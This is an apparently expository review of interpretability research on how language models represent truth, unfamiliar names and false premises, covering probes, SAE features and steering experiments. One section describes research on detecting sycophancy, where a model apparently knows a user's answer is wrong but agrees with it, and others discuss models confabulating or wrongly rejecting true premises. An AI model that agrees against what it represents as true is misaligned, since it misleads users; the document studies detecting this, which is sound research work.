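All three cases can occur at different depths of one model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes from layer 4 to layer 10 were almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that they ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and $t_G$ for about 10%, while each accounted for about 33% at layer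 12. By the middle layers, $t_G$ dominated and the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues think the two-direction picture from Bürger and colleagues reflects a passing stage in the model's processing, because it came from layer 12 of the closely related Llama 3 8B. The reversal also appears in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which belongs to another model family. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that a direction fitted to affirmative statements in that model had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both forms reached 0.954 on negated statements.

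These results matter for SAEs because they are often trained on a single layer. A feature from an early layer might be active on mismatched pairs such as Paris and Italy. It would seem to detect falsehoods very well on any dataset without negation, but it would also be active on "Paris is not in Italy", which is true. The relevant layer also depends on the kind of claim. Poulis and colleagues could detect the truth of simple facts in early to middle layers, but the truth of arithmetic only in much later layers.

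SAE features also differ from probe directions because their activations can't be negative. A probe can use a single direction for both true and false statements, with positive values for "true" and negative values for "false". An SAE would need two features to do this, and might learn only one of them.

### What one general direction leaves out

The general direction carries over to new subjects. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier based on $t_G$ on five topics, including chemical symbols and animal classes, and tested it on a sixth. Its accuracy was 94%, averaged over the choice of held-out topic. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements did equally well, so much of the benefit probably comes from including negated examples. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data, accuracy fell to 75% for the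 $t_G$ classifier and 70% for logistic regression.

Some truth-related information also lies outside the two directions. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the vectors for city statements, a new probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones. They suggest that the model has other features that correlate with truth on a single topic.

To measure what a single direction misses, Vicidomini compared a full linear probe with the direction along which matched true and false sentences differed most. On 45 pairs of common facts, the direction had an AUROC of 0.94 and the probe 0.99. On 250 pairs of more obscure facts, the direction scored 0.79 and the probe 0.85. When Vicidomini mixed those obscure facts with questions about popular misconceptions, the direction's AUROC fell to 0.64, while the probe's was 0.84. At least in this small model, a single direction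 separates true from false statements much better in uniform material than in varied material.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction (such as Frodo carrying the Ring) and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but did little better than guessing on lies that the model told to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked well on all of them, so a general direction exists, even though probes trained on one kind may not find it.

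After four general directions were removed, new probes trained separately on each kind of truth remained accurate on their own kind but dropped towards chance on the others. Steering along the narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers, whereas steering along the general one made it slightly worse. A feature for falsehood in general could therefore be useful for detecting false statements even if the model does not use it to choose its answers.

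### Impossible statements and false ones

In *When Language Describes the Impossible* (August 2026), Lee studied SAE features in Google's Gemma 3 4B using 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Each case had one standard wording, three variations and a coherent counterpart, such as a square drawn inside a circle, making 85 prompts. The model had to label each prompt as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined (an open conceptual question). Lee recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered.

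Linear probes separated coherent from incoherent prompts moderately well when Lee tested them on cases with no version in the training data. Their accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was highest at layer 18, at 0.79. It was 0.69 at layer 12, the layer of Lee's SAE. Classifiers that used only the words and letters in the statement reached at most 0.52.

The SAE has 16,384 features, and an average of about 11 were active per prompt. For each of the four labels, Lee chose two candidate features that were active on at least 5% of that label's prompts and had a high average strength on them compared with prompts for the other labels.

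Feature 753 looked the most specific because it was active only on paradox prompts, but it was active on just three of the 32 (9%). Each paradox appears in four wordings, so all three prompts could be versions of the same one. The feature's AUROC as a paradox detector is about 0.55. Chance could also explain the pattern. If a feature is active on three of the 85 prompts at random, all three will be paradox prompts about one time in twenty, and Lee had thousands of features to choose from.

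Lee warns that the same 85 prompts were used to select and display the features, and calls the features candidates rather than established detectors. The activations of some candidates also correlated with the length of the residual stream vector, at up to 0.91. The model's answer is another possible confound. The model labelled 58 of the 85 prompts as paradoxes, so a feature that is active just before the answer might reflect the upcoming word "paradox".

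These prompts cannot show whether a feature responds to false statements in general or only to impossible ones. The coherent counterparts describe possible situations, and the set includes no ordinary false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". As Lee notes, a false statement can be internally coherent. A feature labelled "contradiction" or "impossible" should therefore not count as a falsehood feature until someone has tested it on ordinary false statements.

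### A truth direction made of SAE features

*The Hypocrisy Gap* (Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda, 2026) builds a truth direction from many SAE features. The aim is to detect sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer, when the model appears to represent that answer as false.

The researchers start with neutral prompts. Each prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the claim is factually correct, yes or no. Every question appears once with the correct answer and once with a plausible wrong one. The researchers record the strength of every feature at the prompt's last token and put the features on a common scale. They then train a sparse logistic regression to separate true claims from false ones. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the truth direction $v$.

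The same question then appears under pressure. The user proposes the wrong answer, and the model has to explain in a few sentences whether the user is correct and end with a verdict. The method computes two scores for each question:

$$T = v \cdot z_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad F = v \cdot z_{\text{explanation}}$$

Here $z_{\text{neutral}}$ holds the feature strengths on the neutral prompt with the correct answer, and $z_{\text{explanation}}$ holds the average strengths over the model's reply under pressure. The researchers standardise both scores across all questions and define the hypocrisy gap as $H = T - F$. If $T$ is 1.2 and $F$ is −0.5, the gap is 1.7, which they take as a sign that the model recognised the truth but explained it away. If $T$ is the same but $F$ is 1.0, the gap is 0.2.

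The table shows how well the gap detected agreement with the user. The baseline compares the model's probabilities for the two verdicts before it starts its reply. The middle column uses $F$ alone, with low values counting as signs of sycophancy, so its figures are one minus the AUROCs that Shiromani and colleagues report for $F$.

| Model | Gap ($H$) | $F$ alone, reversed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
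| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The gap beat the baseline in all three models, but the baseline was no better than guessing. Only the Gemma result is strong, and the uncertainty range for Qwen includes 0.5. When the researchers kept only the questions where the truth direction indicated that the model knew the correct answer, the AUROCs stayed similar, at 0.74, 0.55 and 0.56.

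On Gemma and Llama, the explanation score alone did slightly better than the gap, so subtracting it from the supposed internal belief did not help. $F$ also averages over the whole reply, including the line with the verdict, so it may partly measure the answer it is supposed to detect.

The neutral prompts have a similar weakness, because the correct reply is "Yes" to every true claim and "No" to every false one. The researchers record the features just before the model replies, so the regression could learn to predict the reply instead of whether the claim is true. Reversing the question, so that "Yes" means the claim is false, would separate these two possibilities. Shiromani and colleagues accept that their direction may depend on the prompt template.

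An appendix reports much higher AUROCs, 0.96 for Gemma 7B and 0.94 for Mistral 7B, after the researchers adjusted existing SAEs using part of the sycophancy data. They describe these SAEs as specialised diagnostic tools that may not work on other tasks. SAEs they trained from scratch on the same benchmark reached only about 0.53. The high scores therefore come from training for this task, so they are not evidence that an ordinary SAE contains a falsehood feature.

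### One "truthful" feature on exam questions

Feature 45142 in a layer 20 SAE for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, seemed to be active on correct answers. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a post from the MATS research training programme, describes how researchers used this feature and two others from the same SAE to approximate a direction that makes the model agree with users.

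They tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For each question, they added each of the four answer letters in turn, recorded the feature's strength on that letter, and chose the letter where it was strongest. According to the post's summary, single "truthful" features were most active on the correct answer 56.1% of the time. The model itself answers 68.8% correctly.

According to the body of the post, the researchers turned the task into a choice between "correct" and "incorrect" before computing the 56.1%. Guessing on a balanced version of that task would give 50%, so the feature would be only slightly better than chance. If they instead counted how often the correct letter came first out of four, guessing would give 25% and the feature did well.

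Feature 45142 performed much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, than on MMLU, where three other features matched its accuracy. The researchers also noted that it was active on repeated phrases, which suggests that it may respond to a pattern in the text. Even a good result would only show that a feature responds to whether an answer letter matches a question, and the feature might not respond the same way to false statements in ordinary prose.

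### One feature, several, or many

Probe results are evidence against a single feature that captures all falsehood. Several models have a general truth direction, but they also have narrower signals, and one direction does poorly on mixed material. The SAE results are consistent with this but add little support. The SAE experiments above don't include results for a single feature on plain true and false statements from unseen topics, with and without "not", so a good general feature could still exist.

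An SAE might learn narrow falsehood features even if the model has one general truth direction. A dictionary with separate features for cities and falsehood needs both to be active to represent a false claim about a city, while one with a feature for false claims about cities needs only that feature. Training favours using fewer active features, so it could produce the combined one. The number of falsehood features in a dictionary would then be weak evidence of how many truth directions the model has.

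On present evidence, several narrower features together with a weaker general signal look likeliest. That signal could itself be spread over many features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a truth probe down into SAE features and removes them in sets of 16, with results that a later section covers. The three possibilities predict different results in tests that nobody would need a new kind of SAE to run:

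| Test | One general feature | Several narrow features | A signal spread over many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single feature on unseen topics | Nearly as good as a linear probe | Good on related topics, near chance on others | Weak on all topics |
| Adding more features to the detector | Little improvement | Improvement on each newly covered topic | Slow improvement on all topics |
| Ablating the best feature, then training a new probe | Much less accurate on all topics | Less accurate on a few topics | Almost unchanged |

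Each test needs equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, because otherwise a feature that responds to mismatched words would look like a general falsehood feature. The ablation test also needs a control in which random features are ablated.

Another check is to run the same linear probe on the original residual stream and on the SAE's reconstruction of it. If the probe separates true from false statements only on the original vectors, the signal is mostly in the reconstruction error.

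## Features for unfamiliar names and the answer "I don't know"

Language models often invent answers about people, films and places that rarely appear in their training data. A feature that is active on unfamiliar names could therefore help predict a false answer before the model writes it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such features in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, along with features that are active on names the model can recall facts about. Strengthening these features changed whether Gemma answered a question or declined. Researchers have since found a similar familiarity signal in other models, but their results conflict on whether it controls the answer.

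### Sorting names by what the model can recall

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a free database of facts. They had each model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. The sorting is rough, because a model can guess a fact about an unfamiliar name, or may have learned facts that the test leaves out.

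They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and counted how often each SAE feature was active there. If $f_U$ is the share of unknown names that activate a feature and $f_K$ is the share of known names that do, the feature's separation score for unknown names is

$$s = f_U - f_K$$

The score for known names subtracts the two rates in the opposite order. A feature that is active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones has a score $s$ of 0.6 for unknown names. A detector based only on whether this feature is active would have an AUROC of $0.5 + s/2$, or 0.8.

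To find features that are not tied to one subject, Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs and ranked it by the lowest of the four scores. They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top known-name feature is at layer 13 and the top unknown-name feature is at layer 15.

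This design avoids the cue-word problem because known and unknown names appear in the same sentence templates, but the names can still differ in form. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) compared famous Polish athletes with invented ones and found that the number of tokens in a name separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on the tokenizer.

### "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men"

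Small changes to a name changed which feature was active. The known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how many of them activated each feature.

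| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For unknown names | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| For known names | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The pattern is in the expected direction, but the unknown-name feature in the smallest model missed nearly half of the new songs. The researchers acknowledge that some titles may already have been in the training data.

The features might instead track how predictable a token is, since the end of a famous title is easy to guess. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text and found almost no correlation between how strongly the features activate and the token's probability (0.067 for the known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B and 0.000 for the unknown-name feature). For the known-name feature, this is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks, because the feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Even if those tokens were one standard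 deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.08.

Questions about the altered titles also contain false premises. "Who directed the movie 20 Angry Men?" assumes that the film exists. But the unknown-name feature does not necessarily detect that this assumption is false. Ferrando and colleagues chose the feature using names of real things from Wikidata, so the selection also favored features that are active on real but obscure films. A question about an obscure film has a true premise but should still activate the feature. By contrast, "When did Michael Jordan win Wimbledon?" has a false premise but contains only famous names, so the feature would probably stay inactive.

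Brzezinka's experiment supports this reading, although it used measures of overall activity and linear probes instead of an SAE. It tested four Polish-language Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure, and invented names. The activity measures separated famous names about equally well from invented ones (AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00) and from obscure real ones (0.96 to 1.00). A detector of false premises would have to separate the obscure names from the invented ones.

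A model's familiarity with a name is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. The 1.5B model separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, yet under a strict grader it described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The 11B model did so for 19. A limit on answer length caused part of the failure, but small models also identified athletes correctly and then invented achievements for them. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports a similar error in Arabic, where Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

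Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that differ between right and wrong answers, excluding questions the model declined to answer. The best one in the older Gemma 2B chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text it was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and "was not disclosed", so it appears to respond to missing information in general, which makes it different from the feature for unfamiliar names. It also detects errors less accurately than the familiarity features detect whether a name is familiar.

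### Steering Gemma to decline or to invent

The SAEs were trained on the base versions of Gemma 2, which only continue text. Ferrando and colleagues tested steering on the chat versions, which Google had also trained to decline some questions they cannot answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown names of each type and counted replies containing stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information". To steer the model, they added the feature's decoder direction, scaled to about twice the length of the residual stream vector, at the last token of the name and at the tokens between the question and the reply.

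Steering Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every question. It could also make the model say it was unable to give LeBron James's birthplace. Steering with the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent an answer instead of refusing. When asked about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, the model described a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

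The researchers used two kinds of control. They repeated the steering with ten random features at the same layer and strength. They also edited the model so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction. If $d$ is that direction, with length 1, the edit changes every output $o$ to

$$o' = o - (o \cdot d)\, d$$

The edited model declined far less often, which suggests that the direction contributes to refusals even without steering. But the edit applies at every layer and token, so it removes more than one SAE feature's contribution. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but smaller effects, except that steering with the known-name feature did not reduce refusals in Llama.

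The replies also varied with steering strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to the model. At strengths of 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500, which is within the range the researchers chose for their main test, it replied that the question seemed to be about a professional soccer player. At 800 and above, it mostly changed the name to "Leo Barnhart".

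Weaker pushes, at a strength of 100, gave some evidence of how the features work. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Pushing the known-name feature raised later heads' attention to the name more than pushing any of ten random features did. Pushing the unknown-name feature lowered that attention more than nine of the ten did. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-name feature outperformed only one of ten random features at lowering attention, although the second-best outperformed nine.

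Steering these features had less effect on Gemma's answers about its own knowledge than on its refusals. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it tended towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted this preference only slightly in the expected directions.

### Declining as the default in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) proposed a fuller mechanism for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Anthropic researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that rebuilds the outputs of the model's layers instead of the residual stream. Like an SAE, it has a large dictionary of sparse features, here about 30 million. The researchers used these features to draw attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active feature influences other features and the next word.

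When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of such a person. In the graph, the apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant switched this group on, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the group, and Claude answered "Basketball".

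On this account, Claude declines by default and answers when recognition overrides the default. A simplified version treats the strength of the "can't answer" group as

$$c = \max(0,\; b + u - k)$$

where $b$ is the default input, $u$ is the input from unfamiliar-name features and $k$ is the suppression from recognition. The numbers below are invented to show the logic.

| Question about | $b$ | $u$ | $k$ | $c$ | Reply |
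|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Declines |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Answers correctly |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Invents an answer |

In the third row, Claude answered when it should have declined. Asked to name a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. Recognising the name was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, even though Claude could not recall a paper by him. Claude declined once the researchers had inhibited these features substantially. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

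Other interventions mostly fitted the account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to the account's prediction, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make Claude decline. The changes to the features also had to be large compared with their normal strengths, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples here are selected from those successes.

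The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant corrects or questions the premise of a request, which makes them relevant to false premises but hard to interpret on their own. In a preliminary case study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the same model was instructed to act as a preschool student and answered that it did not know the square root of 27, which it gives correctly by default. Features for role-playing a child had strengthened its "I don't know" features, so an active "I don't know" feature can reflect what a character would say.

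### The Gemma features at ordinary strengths

In October 2026, Che and Li tested the same two Gemma 2 2B features without pushing them beyond their normal range. They paired a question about an unknown name with a matching question about a known one, then copied the feature's strength from the first prompt into the second. If the feature carries the decision to decline, the model should now decline the question about the known name more often. The measure is the share of the natural gap that the copying reproduces:

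$$\rho = \frac{\text{rate after copying} - \text{rate on known names}}{\text{rate on unknown names} - \text{rate on known names}}$$

If a model declined 60% of the unknown-name questions and 10% of the known-name ones, and copying raised the known-name rate to 15%, $\rho$ would be 0.1.

Che and Li reproduced the findings that the features separate known from unknown names and that large pushes to them have a strong effect. But copying natural values of either feature reproduced only a small fraction of the gap between known and unknown names. Setting the unknown-name feature anywhere within its natural range barely changed how often the model declined to answer.

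They also tested whether the known-name feature helps the model recall facts. Models answer more accurately when a question uses a thing's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the feature's strength from the common name to the alias did not recover that advantage. The method can detect effects at natural strengths, since it detected one for a separate direction that controls whether models refuse instructions.

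The familiarity signal as a whole may matter more than a single SAE feature. Che and Li built a direction from the difference between the model's average activity on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the direction's value from unknown-name questions had a strong effect, but replacing it with the value from known names did little to stop the model declining. In Gemma, removing the signal had more effect than adding it. Neither result is what we would expect if a single signal controlled whether the model declines.

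### A replication on Qwen3.6-27B

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same kind of feature in a much larger reasoning model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best single SAE feature separated known from unknown names across different types with an AUROC of 0.814 (uncertainty range 0.731–0.898), while a linear probe reached 0.887 (0.823–0.941). Because the ranges overlap, Vicentino treats the two as statistically indistinguishable, but the sample does not rule out a sizeable difference.

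Vicentino then asked whether the feature could improve calibration, here meaning that the model answers when it knows the answer and declines when it doesn't. Steering with the single feature had no effect. Ablating the top 200 features, about 0.3% of the dictionary, had an effect four to eight standard deviations beyond that of ablating 200 random ones. The ablation therefore appeared successful by the usual standard, which is comparison with random features.

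Claude judged the answers with and without the ablation. On known names, the ablation raised wrong answers from 62% to 77% and lowered correct answers from 8% to 0%. The remaining replies, which would include refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. The model was therefore confabulating more. The control had ruled out that any disturbance of this size would do the same, but it could not show whether the change was an improvement.

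The model's starting accuracy on questions about "known" names was also oddly low, at 8%. It seems that either the model recognises many of these names but cannot answer the questions about them, or the label "known" is too generous. Either way, the model had few correct answers to lose, so the fall to 0% is less informative than the rise in wrong answers.

### The first word of a refusal

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) directly compares refusals with wrong answers. The test has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Most concern events after the models' training data ended, and the rest cover both well-known and obscure facts. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. It declined only questions about recent events, and its refusals almost always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

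Kazei searched the 32,768 features of an SAE applied to the residual stream near the end of the model, just before the model starts its reply. Feature 2191 stood out for its strength on refusals, the difference between its strength on refusals and on wrong answers, and its alignment with a linear probe for refusals. It most strongly promotes forms of "as", including the Chinese equivalent. The feature was active before every refusal but also before 49% of wrong answers. A classifier that used only whether the feature was active would have an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the linear probe.

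Steering along the feature by a little under half the length of the residual stream vector made a refusal opening the most likely first word for all 30 wrong answers tested. But only about a third of the replies went on to decline. The others opened with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Kazei got the same rate by forcing the model to begin with the same first words, without changing its activations. The feature's effect on the reply therefore seems to come entirely from the first word.

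Several other features were active on refusals but did not produce their wording. One feature associated with "Sorry" was active on 97% of refusals, but increasing its activation produced no apologies.

The same search found no feature that marks wrong answers. The features most active before wrong answers concerned the question's topic or phrasing. Kazei's explanation is that this model tries to answer by default and confabulates when the fact is missing, so confabulation is not a separate state that a feature could mark. However, the SAE reconstructed only half of the variance in these vectors, and a feature for wrong answers could lie in the other half.

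Steering the model away from refusal did not reveal hidden knowledge either. The strongest such steering along the probe's direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Kazei reports the same overall pattern for feature 2191.

### Medical questions

Participants in an interpretability hackathon applied the idea to medical questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE made by the company Goodfire. The model had to judge whether a student's answer to a multiple-choice question was right. The team reported that steering cut hallucinations by almost 6% from a baseline of 26%, though it is unclear whether this means percentage points or a share of the baseline rate.

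The feature that reduced hallucinations was labelled "Medical imaging techniques and procedures", which has no obvious connection to the model's knowledge of its own limits. Steering it at other strengths raised the hallucination rate to as much as 75%. The team's more promising candidate, labelled as a rule against recommending medical interventions, only increased hallucinations. The experiment had no random-feature control, so the reduction could be a side effect of disturbing the model at a strength that happened to help.

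The same team looked for features that were active on disease names the model could not identify. The most distinctive had labels about nonsensical input or a need for clarification, and similar features were active on questions about invented diseases. However, no feature was active on nearly all unknown names but only a few known ones. Classifiers trained on the features to predict hallucinations were only about 60% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

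### Where the accounts conflict

The studies agree that models represent whether a name is familiar, and that researchers can read this signal before the model answers. They also agree that making a model more willing to answer mostly leads it to make up answers. Recognition features do not supply missing facts such as Wilson Brown's birthday or Michael Batkin's sport.

The results differ on which kind of feature has the stronger effect. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost everything, while strengthening the known-name feature did little. In Claude, the known-answer features changed the reply, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to cause a refusal. One possible reason is that Ferrando and colleagues also strengthened features at the tokens just before the reply, where a large edit could directly affect the opening words.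 Che and Li's finding that edits of ordinary strength have little effect is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

The default also differs between models. Kazei contrasts Gemma and Claude, which decline unless they recognize the name, with Qwen3-1.7B. The evidence for Gemma is mixed, since without steering it declined only some of the questions about unknown names. Brzezinka counted only two refusals and one hedge in the Bielik models' 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom were invented. Llama 3.2 3B, however, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly.

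These differences most likely come from training after the initial text-prediction stage. When the researchers had Claude continue plain text instead of acting as the assistant, it said that Michael Batkin plays pickleball. Kazei notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they had answered confidently but wrongly, and found no equivalent in the published descriptions of Qwen3 or Gemma. The same familiarity feature could therefore lead to a refusal in one model and not affect the reply in another.

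The failure of single-feature steering on Qwen3.6-27B is easier to reconcile with the Gemma result because the two studies measured different outcomes. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals, so steering that makes a model decline questions about LeBron James raises their count even though it makes the model's refusals less appropriate. Vicentino's test required the model to decline the right questions. To compare the models fairly, researchers would need to steer each one within its natural range, on both known and unknown names, and count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

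## How models represent and reject false premises in questions

Features for unfamiliar names are not enough to detect false premises, because a question can rest on a false premise even when every name in it is famous. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that leave false premises uncorrected, uses the example of a request to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008. The car is well known, but it launched in 2012.

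### Three steps to a correction

To correct the date, a model has to get through three steps, and each can fail while the others work.

| Step | In the Model S request | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the fact | The model can recall that the launch was in 2012. | Ask when the Model S launched. |
| Registering the conflict | The model's internal activity differs because 2008 is the wrong year. | Compare its activity with that on the same request about 2012. |
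| Saying so | The reply corrects the year. | Read the reply. |

If a question gives the wrong year for a launch, such as 2008, and a model repeats it, the model may have learned the wrong year. It may also have learned the right year but not compared it with the question, or detected the conflict and answered anyway. A correction can also be misleading evidence that the model detected the error, because a model that objects to every question would object to this one too.

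When Chen and colleagues sent the request on its own to DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, it replied that Tesla launched the Model S to customers in 2012 and that the company's 2008 car was the Roadster. When they put the same request into a longer prompt about a literature review, which asked for LaTeX, formal academic prose and nothing beyond the outline, the model described the "public debut" of a Model S prototype in 2008. We cannot tell from the second reply alone whether the model registered the conflict between the request and the correct launch date.

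### How often models object

Rejection rates can differ widely between models. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) asked three models 1,104 German questions, three times each. Every question placed a politician at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke to the Christian Democrats. GPT-4o rejected the premise in 84% of its replies, Llama 3 8B in 16% and Mistral 7B in 2%. The paper's text gives 50% for Llama, but its tables show that this is the share of replies that accepted the premise.

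GPT-4o rejected 94% of the false premises about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, but only 74% of those about ordinary ones, such as speeches. The model may therefore have rejected premises partly because they described something unlikely, and a feature that responds to unlikely scenes could be mistaken for a false-premise feature.

Reasoning helped a little in the test by Sathyanathan and colleagues, raising overall accuracy by 2–11 percentage points, but even reasoning models often accepted false claims. Part of the improvement on false claims can come from models disagreeing more often in general. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B handled 67% of false claims correctly, up from 55%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 77% to 70%.

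*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 80% for rejecting false premises, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores are not comparable with those in earlier cards. They also predate Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

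### The cost of objecting to sound questions

A high rejection rate is good only if the model also accepts true premises. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for catching false premises on four benchmarks, using questions with true premises as well as questions with false ones. The methods that caught more false premises almost always wrongly corrected more true ones too.

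Wang and colleagues traced the problem to fact-checking. Many of the methods first list a question's assumptions and then have a model check each one, and the models tended to reject whatever they could not confirm. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the correct list of assumptions about cancer without any reference texts, it rejected 93 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. It did better on simple facts from Wikidata, where it accepted 222 of 300 true assumptions.

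Whether looking for false premises improves a model's answers overall depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false premises in about 13%. When they weighted questions with and without false premises in that proportion, answering directly scored better than every method that looked for false premises. The 13% is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the rate may be higher for questions about medicine or law. Even so, any feature that makes a model object more often needs to be tested on questions without false premises.

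### Asking the model and reading its activity

CREPE is a benchmark of questions from the Reddit forum *Explain Like I'm Five*. Human annotators marked about a quarter of them as having a false premise. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 500 CREPE questions with false premises and 500 without.

Wagner compared what the models reported when asked with two linear readouts of their internal activity, neither of which used an SAE. One was a linear probe, and the other was a mean-difference direction, like those Marks and Tegmark computed from average vectors. For each question, Wagner recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The table gives AUROCs on held-out questions.

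| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether it can answer correctly | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Asked whether the premise is false | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Asked whether its own answer is true | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Mean-difference direction | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
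| Probe trained on a different benchmark | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Asking the models whether a question had a false premise gave AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.67, apart from one result below chance. Both readouts trained on CREPE did better in every model. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for detecting false premises (0.49–0.58), because they answered false-premise questions about as confidently as sound ones. Wording explains only part of the internal signal, since a classifier given only the question's words reached 0.59.

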